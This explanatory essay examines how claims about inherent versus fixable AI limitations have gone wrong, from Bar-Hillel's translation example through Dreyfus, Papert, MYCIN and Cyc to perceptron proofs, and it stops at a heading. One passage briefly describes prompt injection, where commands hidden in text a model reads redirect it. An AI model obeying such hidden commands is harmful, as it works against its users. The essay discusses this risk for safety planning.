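# Why judgements about which AI limitations are inherent so often go wrong

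## What it means to call an AI limitation inherent or fixable

When an artificial intelligence system fails at a task, some people think the failure is inherent to that kind of system, while others expect it to disappear with more computing power, better training or a fairer test. This disagreement is nearly as old as the field, and one of the first clear cases comes from machine translation.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and one of the first people to earn a living from machine translation, had concluded by 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives a short story as evidence. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Any English reader takes the pen to be a playpen, since a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.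 Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to reach that reading. The computer would have to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, along with every other fact of that sort. This would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Storing facts would not be enough either, because the computer would also have to draw inferences from them when a person would, and nobody had a serious proposal for making it do so. For example, someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end.

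The failure lasted for decades and then disappeared unevenly. Farrell's *You, human* (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 still translated Bar-Hillel's sentence about a box in a pen into Italian with "penna", the writing tool, while Google Translate and DeepL both chose "recinto", an enclosure such as a sheep pen. In a February 2026 post on The Universe of Discourse, *Language models imply world models*, Anthropic's model Claude answered that the pen was probably a playpen or an animal pen, because a box would not fit inside a writing pen. The blogger suspected that Claude had seen Bar-Hillel's essay in its training text, so he tried a new question, "what suit was the king", and Claude took "suit" in the playing-card sense.

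A limitation is a task that a system, or a kind of system, does not perform to a stated standard. It is inherent if no system of a stated kind can overcome it within stated resources, however people train or use the system. A fixable limitation, which some writers call superficial, goes away with more scale, different data or training, better use or a better test, without changing the kind of system. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents, instead calls failures "contingent" if better engineering will probably fix them and "fundamental" if they may require a new architecture, meaning a new design for the system's computation rather than a change in its size, data, training method or tools. It also acknowledges that some problems are partly contingent and partly fundamental.

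### Three kinds of system

Most disputed claims concern one of three kinds of system, and "AI" has been the everyday word for each of them in turn.

Programs with hand-written rules came first. People write down a dictionary, a grammar or a specialist's know-how, and the computer applies it. Expert systems, which imitate the judgement of specialists such as doctors, work this way, and so does SYSTRAN, a translation program in use since the 1960s. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, examine how SYSTRAN handles "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." The grammar allows "duck" to mean either a bird or a movement. A human reader can tell from the football that it means the movement, but SYSTRAN's rules don't take the next sentence into account, so the program may well translate "duck" as the bird. This weakness is called brittleness,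 which means that a system tends to fail badly just outside the cases its builders foresaw.

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Nobody writes rules for it. Instead, training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Even before neural networks took over translation, learning from examples helped systems handle ambiguous words such as "duck". In an illustration by Centrone and colleagues, a statistical system trained on English and French novels gives the French verb for ducking a probability of 0.9 when "football" is nearby, and the bird 0.1. But training can fail to find weights that compute a function even when such weights exist, so expressivity (whether they exist) is different from learnability (whether training finds them).

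Transformer language models are also neural networks. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token by weighing the earlier ones against each other, a mechanism called attention. Two important additions are chain of thought, which is intermediate text the model writes before its answer and can then read back, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) reserves the word "agent" for a model that acts on an environment through external tools and receives feedback from it, and treats chain of thought as only one ingredient of an agent.

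### The claim in four parts

Calling an AI limitation inherent means claiming that no system in class C, with resources up to R, can do task T to level L. R covers computing power, data, thinking time and number of attempts. People rarely state all of C, R, T and L, and changing any one of them can make a true claim false.

Judgements about limitations can go wrong by stretching C, the class of systems a claim covers, beyond what the argument supports. Bar-Hillel's "imaginable program" covers every program there could be, but his argument was about dictionaries and rules that somebody would have to write. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) put it more carefully, saying that some in the field felt machine translation had reached an impasse it would hardly leave "without a radical change in the whole approach". That claim has held up for hand-written rules, but it is false if applied to computers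 in general. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It argues that a language model has no mechanism for planning or backtracking within a single forward pass, which is one run of the network and yields one token, and then attributes any appearance of planning to patterns in the training data. That does not follow for a model that can write out a plan, read it back and abandon it, because such a model makes thousands of passes and belongs to a different C. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) is more careful. It announces an "inherent ambiguity barrier" but says that the argument assumes current architectures and training protocols, so the argument would not cover a model trained in a new way.

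T is also hard to specify. Bar-Hillel granted that an ad hoc procedure could get the pen sentence right, but replied that it would fail on the next example. His task was therefore the open-ended family of sentences whose meaning depends on how the world is, which is why the blogger's question about the king is a better test than the famous pen sentence. A task can also be so broad that the claim is true but tells us almost nothing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) discusses a proof that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. That limit applies to AI, but it still allows a machine that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

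Whether an AI system has a given limitation can depend on how often it must succeed. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the task lengths at which it expects a model to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, these were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The claim "GPT-5 cannot do hour-long software tasks" was therefore false at the 50% level and true at the 80% level, on the same runs. Success rates also differed between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Even the best systems can fall short of a stricter standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,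 Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two that top its own capability index.

Whether a limitation looks inherent also depends on R, the computing budget, though this is easier to miss. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines what a model can solve relative to that budget, with one threshold near zero for the statistically impossible and a higher one for the reliably solvable. In the wide band between them, the result depends on the budget. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, ten attempts produce a success about one time in ten, and 500 attempts produce one more than 99% of the time. If there is a way to recognise the right answer, such as checking a proof by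 computer, a task that looks hopeless after ten attempts can be solved reliably with 500.

### One success against many failures

The claim that a limitation is inherent is a universal negative, so a single success would refute it. No number of failures can prove it, because they come only from the systems people happened to try and the ways they tried them. For example, GPT-4's "penna" was a failure, but it gave no indication of how Google Translate would handle the same sentence. Because impossibility claims can be refuted but not proved in this way, Armstrong and colleagues treat them as predictions, like the prediction from energy conservation that no perpetual motion machine will ever work.

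One lucky or memorised answer does not refute the claim that a model lacks a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline across many questions and prompts, and survives small rewordings. The standard of evidence for failures should be at least as strict, but it seldom is. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may miss a single item because of random variation in its output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that the same agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others, because random sampling sometimes leads it away from a workable approach. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what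 it shows on a given test. Inferring a lack of competence from bad performance therefore needs a separate argument.

Failures are still evidence. If several groups try hard, with different models and generous budgets, and all fail, the limitation is more likely to be inherent. Trends are better evidence than results from a single point in time, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of agent evaluations, sensibly asks which failures are shrinking over time and which are not. But showing that a limitation can never be fixed, rather than that a fix is unlikely, takes an in-principle argument based on how a system is built or trained, not on tests. Bar-Hillel had such an argument, but it relied on the false premise that somebody would have to compile the encyclopedia. Nobody compiled it, yet language models picked up much of its content from text that people had written for other reasons.

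### Where a failure can arise

Between the observed failure and the verdict "inherent" stand at least eight places where the cause may lie.

| Layer | How the failure arises | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The test | The question is ambiguous, the answer key is wrong, or software misreads a correct answer | A corrected test |
| The way people ask | The prompt, a time limit or a missing tool holds the system below its best | Elicitation: better prompts, fine-tuning, thinking time, tools |
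| Encoding of the input | The system receives the input in a form that hides what matters, as tokens hide spelling | Another encoding |
| Data | The training material lacks the needed cases or teaches a wrong pattern | Other data |
| Size | The network has too few weights or had too little training | More scale |
| Training method | A good setting of the weights exists, but training does not find it | Another objective or procedure |
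| Architecture | No setting of the weights gives the right behaviour | Another architecture, or a use that escapes the constraint, such as writing out steps |
| Limits of computation | No program can do the task, or none can in feasible time | Nothing, short of an easier task |

Even the pen sentence has a problem in the top row. Farrell objects that "playpen" was never the only right answer, because Little John may live on a farm and keep his toys among the sheep. The effect of model size is clear in *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), which tests models on words with several senses. On "pound", the larger of two Llama 3 models scored 95%, while the smaller of two Mistral models scored 50%, the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question, so anyone who had tested only the small Mistral could have drawn a pessimistic conclusion.

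Writers on the subject often go straight to architecture when they explain a limitation. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, define fundamental failures as usually "intrinsic to LLM architectures" and include cognitive biases among them. But they trace those biases to human errors in the training text, the transformer's rule that each token can draw only on earlier ones, and feedback training with human raters who are themselves biased. Only the second cause is architectural. Addressing the other two would take different data or different raters, so a bias with all three causes might shrink a good deal without any change to the transformer.

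It is a mistake to blame a particular machine for a limit on all machines. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* uses the halting problem, the theorem that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, to show that some questions cannot be answered with any prompt, "regardless of scale or architecture". This is true, but the same limit applies to a pocket calculator and to whatever replaces the transformer, so it cannot explain why a language model fails where some other program succeeds.

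### Two errors and what they cost

The first error is to call a limit inherent when it is not, as Bar-Hillel did with the pen. New claims of inherent limits appear every year, and some may turn out to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists five limits that it says persist under scaling, including hallucination (confident false statements) and degraded reasoning. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* calls the unreliability of agents "a fundamental architectural limitation" that neither prompting nor scaling will solve, but proposes to fix it by letting agents work inside a lasting workspace, which would change the scaffold and could leave the language model as it is.

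The other error is to call a limit fixable when current methods will not fix it. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, the organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Armstrong and colleagues stress that the organisers were as expert as anyone alive and that the plan was sober in its details. It was still wildly wrong, at a time when a leading IBM computer had 73,728 bits of memory. Bar-Hillel overreached in the argument about pens, but understood how this error arises. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four words, with three choices left for each, cuts that to 3^4, or about eighty. The job then looks nearly done, but the remaining work takes many times the effort of everything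 before it.

Both errors distort forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model was estimated at roughly 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative, though the estimate's uncertainty range was very wide (5.3 to 66 hours). Both errors can also misdirect funding. Bar-Hillel complained in 1960 that researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for full automation when a partly automatic system with a human editor was within reach. That was sound advice for the machines of the day, even if one rejects his argument for it.

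A safety planner who wrongly believes that models can never do some dangerous thing will not guard against it, while one who wrongly believes that a weakness is about to disappear will deploy the system with that weakness unfixed. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that a model reads, is a current example of the second risk. *Agents of Chaos* describes it as structural, because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of token, and warns that making agents more capable without addressing it may widen the safety gap.

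### Scale, scaffolds and new ideas

A 2024 forum post, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, asks three questions about whether language models can reason in general. Is the apparent limitation real? If it is, will scaling solve it, or is it fundamental to language models? If it is fundamental, can scaffolding and tools get round it? The post ties the answers to forecasts of when AI might become dangerous. If the limitation is real and neither scaling nor scaffolding and tools can overcome it, at least one significant breakthrough would still be missing, since a system that cannot manage simple coordination with copies of itself is unlikely to seize power.

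The questions are in a useful order, starting with those that take the least effort to answer, but "scaling or fundamental" leaves out data and training method. The post's author soon moved towards thinking that language models can reason in general, because of better planning results from OpenAI's o1-preview. That model was trained in a new way, and neither size alone nor a scaffold accounts for the improvement.

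Armstrong and colleagues distinguish instead between grind and insight. Grind is hard work and resources applied to a problem with confidence that they will be enough. Insight is required when someone must first have a new and unexpected idea. Managers can estimate grind fairly well, but hardly anyone can predict when an idea will come, so a forecast that assumes grind is only as reliable as the argument that no new idea is needed. This distinction, which they describe as a matter of degree, is separate from the one between inherent and fixable limits. A limit can be inherent to a bare language model and still be overcome by grind, if the remedy is a calculator that engineers already know how to attach. A limit that only a new training method will remove counts as fixable, but it may be years before somebody thinks of the method.

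Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers thin out. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checkable arguments, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This suggests that Claude contributed ideas as well as the routine work one might expect in so long a proof. If computing power can supply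 some of the ideas too, "this needs an insight" is a weaker reason to expect a long wait than it was in 2014.

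## Rule-based programs and expert systems: which limits were real

Bar-Hillel was pessimistic about translation. Five years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar case against most of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus saw real weaknesses in programs built from hand-written rules, but attributed them to digital computers in general. The dispute that followed is easier to judge after looking at one of these programs.

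### How an expert system works and how it fails

An expert system has a list of facts about the case at hand, a set of if-then rules that usually come from a specialist, and an inference engine. The engine is a general program that looks for a rule whose "if" part matches the facts, adds the "then" part to the list, and repeats this until no rule has anything to add. A toy version for treating infections might have three rules:

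1. If the patient has cholera bacteria in the gut, then the infection responds to tetracycline.
2. If the infection responds to tetracycline and the patient is an adult, then tetracycline is suitable.
3. If tetracycline is suitable, then recommend two weeks of it.

Suppose the patient is an adult with cholera bacteria in the gut and severe diarrhoea. Rule 1 matches and adds the fact that the infection responds to tetracycline. Rule 2 then matches, followed by rule 3, and the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and stops. Each step follows correctly from the one before. But cholera can kill by dehydration within hours, and no rule mentions diarrhoea, so the program never uses the most urgent fact on the list.

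MYCIN, a real program developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on blood infections and meningitis, made this mistake. It used many more rules of this kind and attached a measure of uncertainty to its diagnoses. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reported that when a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before then.

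A fourth rule that puts fluids first would fix the toy program for this patient. But the next patient may be unable to keep fluids down, or the clinic may have no clean water, and somebody would have to anticipate each case and write another rule for it. In MYCIN, even a warning that the patient might die before the drug worked would have needed new vocabulary as well as a new rule, because the program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics but not illness or death. If a user named a bacterium that scientists had identified only after MYCIN was finished, such as the cause of Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". McCarthy added that such brittle programs usually give no sign of having reached their limits.

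The rules also have to come from specialists. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes engineers helping experts to build a system that other people then consult. Getting each rule out of a specialist, writing it down and keeping it up to date is slow work, which people in the field call the knowledge bottleneck.

### What Dreyfus claimed

Hubert Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND hired Hubert as a philosophical consultant to evaluate its new AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon headed (Brey, 2001). Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found instead that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition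 had succeeded early and then met unexpected difficulties. His account of translation relied partly on Bar-Hillel.

Dreyfus's best argument is about betting on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to decide a bet. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. A program can never finish checking every such possibility, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Dreyfus thought people avoid this dilemma by holding such possibilities at the fringe of consciousness without examining them one by one. He thought no programmer could supply this ability or two others, which were telling what is essential to a problem from what is incidental and tolerating ambiguity. Without a tolerance for ambiguity, a program interpreting a sentence runs in a circle, because the meaning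 of each word depends on the context, which consists of other words whose meaning is equally unsettled.

From this he drew a map of what digital computers could and could not be expected to do.

| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning and context do not matter | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
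| Non-formal activity | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal systems | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, proofs in mathematics that no fixed procedure can settle | Slight |

The map combines two claims. The first is that nobody can capture everyday understanding in a list of explicit facts and rules, and the horse race example supports this well. The second is that no digital computer can have such understanding, however people program it, so progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

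To extend his argument from rules to all digital computers, Dreyfus assumed that a machine built on discrete, exact symbols can deal only with information that is itself discrete and exact. That does not follow, because a computer can store the exact number 0.7 as the strength of one connection among millions without that number standing for any single fact. Dreyfus also conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain. He objected that nobody knew the equations for the brain and that solving them would take a prohibitive amount of time. So his claim about all digital computers depended on what people knew and could feasibly compute in 1965.

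He also became more confident as the report went on. He writes that only experiments can determine how far faster machines and better programs will push the frontier, and that the boundary "may be near". Twenty pages later, he writes that the boundary "is near" and that further optimism "borders on self-delusion". His argument in between is that a boundary exists, "near or far off", which gives no reason to think it is close.

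### Papert's list of errors

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a furious reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He said he was debating only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. Much of the memo is abuse, but the errors it identifies are still worth knowing because they can occur in any argument about what machines will never do.

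The one Papert considered most serious was to take the failure of one algorithm as proof that the problem has no solution. Dreyfus had argued that computers would need too long to search enormous lists, as if the only method were to read every entry. Nobody uses a telephone directory like that, since alphabetical order leads almost directly to the name, and programmers already had cleverer methods. Papert gave the name "unthinkable fallacy" to a version of this error in which someone declares a procedure impossible only because they cannot think how to carry it out. (He came close to committing it himself a year later, over neural networks with several layers.)

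Papert's best example of the unthinkable fallacy is the circle of words and context, where understanding each depends on understanding the other. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, x and y also depend on each other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Language is far harder, and Papert granted that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that handle speech, images or text. But he was right that mutual dependence is no obstacle in principle. The attention mechanism in today's language models is one way of handling it.

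Papert also objected to yes-or-no questions such as "can computers play chess?", because some computers can play chess to some degree. Dreyfus had put checkers on the programmable side of his map and chess on the other side. But no computer of the time could search either game to the end, and the difference Papert could identify between them was one of quantity. He took about 7 legal moves per turn as a plausible average for checkers and 30 for chess. Looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, therefore means examining about 7^6 (118,000) sequences in checkers and 30^6 (729 million) in chess. The gap is large, but faster machines and better ways of discarding bad moves can reduce it.

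Dreyfus ignored the size of the machine, and Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Papert argued that even if the failures of the time showed that certain tasks were beyond the computers people had used, that left open whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do them. On his figures, a chess program has about 30 choices at each move, so a thousandfold increase in capacity lets it look about two moves further ahead (30 × 30 = 900). The gain is modest, but it means play can improve steadily as machines grow, rather than stopping suddenly.

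Papert also complained that Dreyfus's evidence was out of date. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from an anthology of early papers published in 1963, and AI was only about a decade old. Dreyfus emphasized a 1960 loss to a ten-year-old novice by a chess program that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written. They had not finished debugging it, and a programming bug is not an inherent limitation.

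### The chess game

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*, an online record of the program's games. The newsletter SIGART printed the game, and its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

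He had a point, because the original sentence begins with "Still" and describes the programs that existed in 1965. Later retellings have made the claim stronger. For example, CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, says Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". The game was also a weak test of the machine. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, calls him "simply a beginner".

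Mac Hack's other results matter more. ChessBase reports that in 1967 it beat a player rated 1500 and won a prize in the lowest class at a local tournament, which put it at about the level of a local club player. Within two years of Dreyfus's report, a digital computer was playing decent amateur chess. His sentence may well have been true when he wrote it, but he also inferred from the weakness of chess programs that a boundary was near, and that inference was wrong.

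### Superhuman humans and four kinds of barrier

The last error is what Papert called the "superhuman human" fallacy, which means crediting people with unlimited powers and then faulting machines for lacking them. Dreyfus had said that a betting program that ignores some facts about a race will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that the same is true of every human bettor, since nobody is perfectly informed. This answers the claim that machines must be inferior, but it does not explain how people so often notice the few facts that matter, and Papert had no program that could do so in everyday life.

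Papert sorted limitations into four kinds. Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers come from gaps in what researchers know, economic barriers from a shortage of money or equipment, and people barriers from a shortage of talented people to develop ideas. He accused Dreyfus of seeing Turing barriers everywhere. For example, a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block, and Dreyfus had cited this as a bad sign for robots that would have to play ping-pong. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made programs easier to write and change, and they knew that slightly different equipment would cut the time to a fraction of a second.

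Papert himself thought that intelligence depends on having a great deal of knowledge. In his view, past experiments had therefore been far too small, and the main obstacles were economic barriers and people barriers. People could at least test this view by spending money, and one attempt began in 1984.

### Can rules make an expert?

By then expert systems were in fashion. In *Mindless Machines*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) predicted that no program using rules extracted from experts would ever surpass those experts. This is a much better claim than the one from 1965, because it applies to a specific kind of program and sets a level of performance those programs will not reach. But the preceding sentence says that most expertise depends on human qualities "that can never be mimicked by a machine", which again covers every possible machine.

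Their argument came from a five-stage model of how people acquire skills, set out in their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*. A learner driver follows rules, such as keeping 200 feet behind the next car at 25 miles per hour. With practice the driver also uses cues that no list of rules captures well, such as the sound of the engine and the demeanour of pedestrians. An expert driver adjusts speed without thinking, because the situation resembles some of the thousands they have met before. On this account, an expert who has to state rules goes back to the ones beginners use. A computer beats beginners because it applies these rules faster and more reliably, but it lacks the experience that makes the expert better.

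If that is right, the knowledge bottleneck is worse than a shortage of interviewers, because much of what the engineers are looking for does not exist as rules. The brothers found support from Edward Feigenbaum, a leading promoter of expert systems. He and the science writer Pamela McCorduck had admitted that experts tend to agree with a proposed rule and then add that anyone who sees enough patients or rocks learns that it isn't true.

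The evidence from actual programs was mixed. Internist-I, a program for general medical diagnosis, missed 18 of 43 confirmed diagnoses in one comparison, while hospital clinicians missed 15 and a panel of experts only 8. That fits the brothers' account. But McCarthy reported that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists in bacterial diseases, provided the specialists had to work in the same way as the program. This contradicts the brothers' statement that expert systems are "never as good as experts", though not their narrower prediction that such systems would never surpass them. So a program with hand-written rules can reach expert level on a well-defined task, as long as its users have the common sense to notice when a case falls outside it, such as a case of cholera, where MYCIN would have let the patient die.

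The brothers also cited David Levy, a British chess master who beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 and concluded that most people in computer chess were taking the wrong approach. He suggested that they study how human masters think. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Its win showed that a machine can surpass experts without thinking as they do. It did not refute the claim about experts' rules, since most of Deep Blue's strength came from search rather than from such rules.

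### From rules to neural networks

After neural networks came back into favour in the 1980s, the brothers Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that rule-based AI was failing because it wrongly assumed that there must be a theory of every domain, and that neural networks did not depend on this assumption. Still, they thought the networks might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A useful network has to generalise to new cases as people would, and the brothers suggested that "perhaps" it would need the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain to do so.

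Four years later, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) dropped the "perhaps". In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, they state that a network must share all of these with the brain, as well as its "socialization", to share the human sense of what counts as a reasonable generalisation. They saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks should not succeed in isolated domains such as chess, but they saw no ground for optimism about general artificial intelligence in the coming century. They were proved right about chess in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combined a neural network with search, learned the game by playing against itself and overtook the leading conventional program.

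The case for resemblance to the brain rests partly on a story that the brothers themselves call a legend. The army trains a network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it does well even on photographs held back from training, but it fails completely on a new set. Somebody then notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers also argued more generally that a network has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all, so two networks can agree on every training case and disagree completely about new ones.

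That difficulty is real, but it doesn't mean that only something like a brain can overcome it. In the tank story, photographs with and without tanks from both days would have removed the misleading cue. The brothers had repeated the mistake of 1965 in a milder form by inferring a requirement for all networks from one that generalised badly and may never have existed. Language models now interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example as people do, without a brain's architecture or initial connections. The idea that "socialization" is needed has held up better, since these models learn from an immense amount of text in which people talk to and about each other.

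### Cyc and the bet on more rules

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, took the opposite view, that brittle programs lacked rules and the remedy was to write more. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It found the prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped making discoveries. When Lenat added rules, it made more, but never for long. He concluded that a program needs a broad foundation of common sense before it can keep learning.

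In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter that foundation by hand as millions of facts and rules about everyday life. He expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would learn the rest by reading ordinary text. Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, with rules added for drawing inferences from it.

Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions, which took roughly $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat repeatedly predicted that the breakthrough was close, but after four decades Cyc showed no sign of general intelligence. His company, Cycorp, survived on military and intelligence funding and, later, commercial work. Its known commercial products did much the same things as ordinary database and expert-system software from larger firms.

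Cyc is far better evidence against hand-written rules than anything Dreyfus had in 1965. Papert could fairly object then that the failures came from tiny experiments, and he mentioned a hundred person-years of programming as the sort of effort that economic barriers ruled out. Cyc received twenty times that. But one failed project cannot prove that every such project must fail. A defender could say that 30 million assertions were too few, or that Lenat represented them the wrong way. Cyc also never took part in public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short or whether the gap was closing.

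The case for a real limit is convincing mainly because there is an explanation for the failure. If people cannot state much of what they know, hiring more of them to write it down will not supply it. Language models later acquired much everyday knowledge without anyone entering it as rules, which suggests that Papert was right that a large amount of knowledge was needed. He and Lenat underestimated how hard it would be for people to enter it by hand.

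### Two verdicts on Dreyfus

Papert wrote that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong". In 2014, however, Armstrong and colleagues called Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and often right for the right reasons. They were all the more impressed because he had no background in AI. They credited him with foreseeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and with recognising how much trouble ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition would cause. They thought his main fault was that he pushed his predictions to extremes, above all when he concluded that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital.

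These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Armstrong and colleagues were mostly judging Dreyfus's forecast and Papert his argument. Dreyfus forecast the progress of rule-based AI better than Papert did. Papert denied that the field was stagnating, yet sixteen years later McCarthy, who had worked on common sense since 1958, still called common sense the key problem facing AI. But Papert was right about the argument, because the failure of some rule-based programs is weak evidence about what a computer can do by other means. "Right for the right reasons" is therefore too generous to Dreyfus on one point. Ambiguity did defeat the programs of the day, but not because digital machines are unable to tolerate it.

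Later results fit this division. Digital computers now translate natural language, which Dreyfus classed as hopeless, and they beat the best human players at chess and go, where he expected only slight progress. Explicit rules still work very well in the simple formal systems where he expected them to, for example in programs that check mathematical proofs line by line.

Even before language models, people could see that a claim about rules is different from a claim about computers. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was working on perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to sort patterns from examples instead of hand-written rules. They could not do much yet, but a digital computer could simulate them.

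## Mathematical proofs of limits: perceptrons and transformers

In 1969 Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what the simplest of Rosenblatt's networks could not do. The theorems are correct, but many readers took them to apply to neural networks in general, a claim that nobody had proved and that turned out to be false.

A proof of a limitation applies only to systems that fit its definitions. For those systems, it covers every setting of the weights, including those nobody has tried, so it looks like the best possible reason to call the limitation inherent. People now make a similar mistake with transformers when they overlook this restriction and apply theorems about models that answer immediately to models that write out their reasoning first.

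### One threshold unit cannot compute XOR

A threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. With two inputs x1 and x2, it outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 > θ. The function XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit must give the correct output for all four combinations of 0 and 1.

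| x1 | x2 | XOR | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w1 > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w1 + w2 ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. The top condition makes θ zero or more, so 2θ is at least θ, and w1 + w2 must be greater than θ. But the bottom condition requires the opposite. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of data or training will make a single unit compute XOR.

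Three units in two layers can compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 only when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The first unit outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1. The second outputs 1 when x1 + x2 > 1.5, meaning both are. The third subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 when the result is greater than 0.5. The result is 0 − 0 = 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 − 0 = 1 when only one is 1, and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are 1.

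### What Minsky and Papert proved

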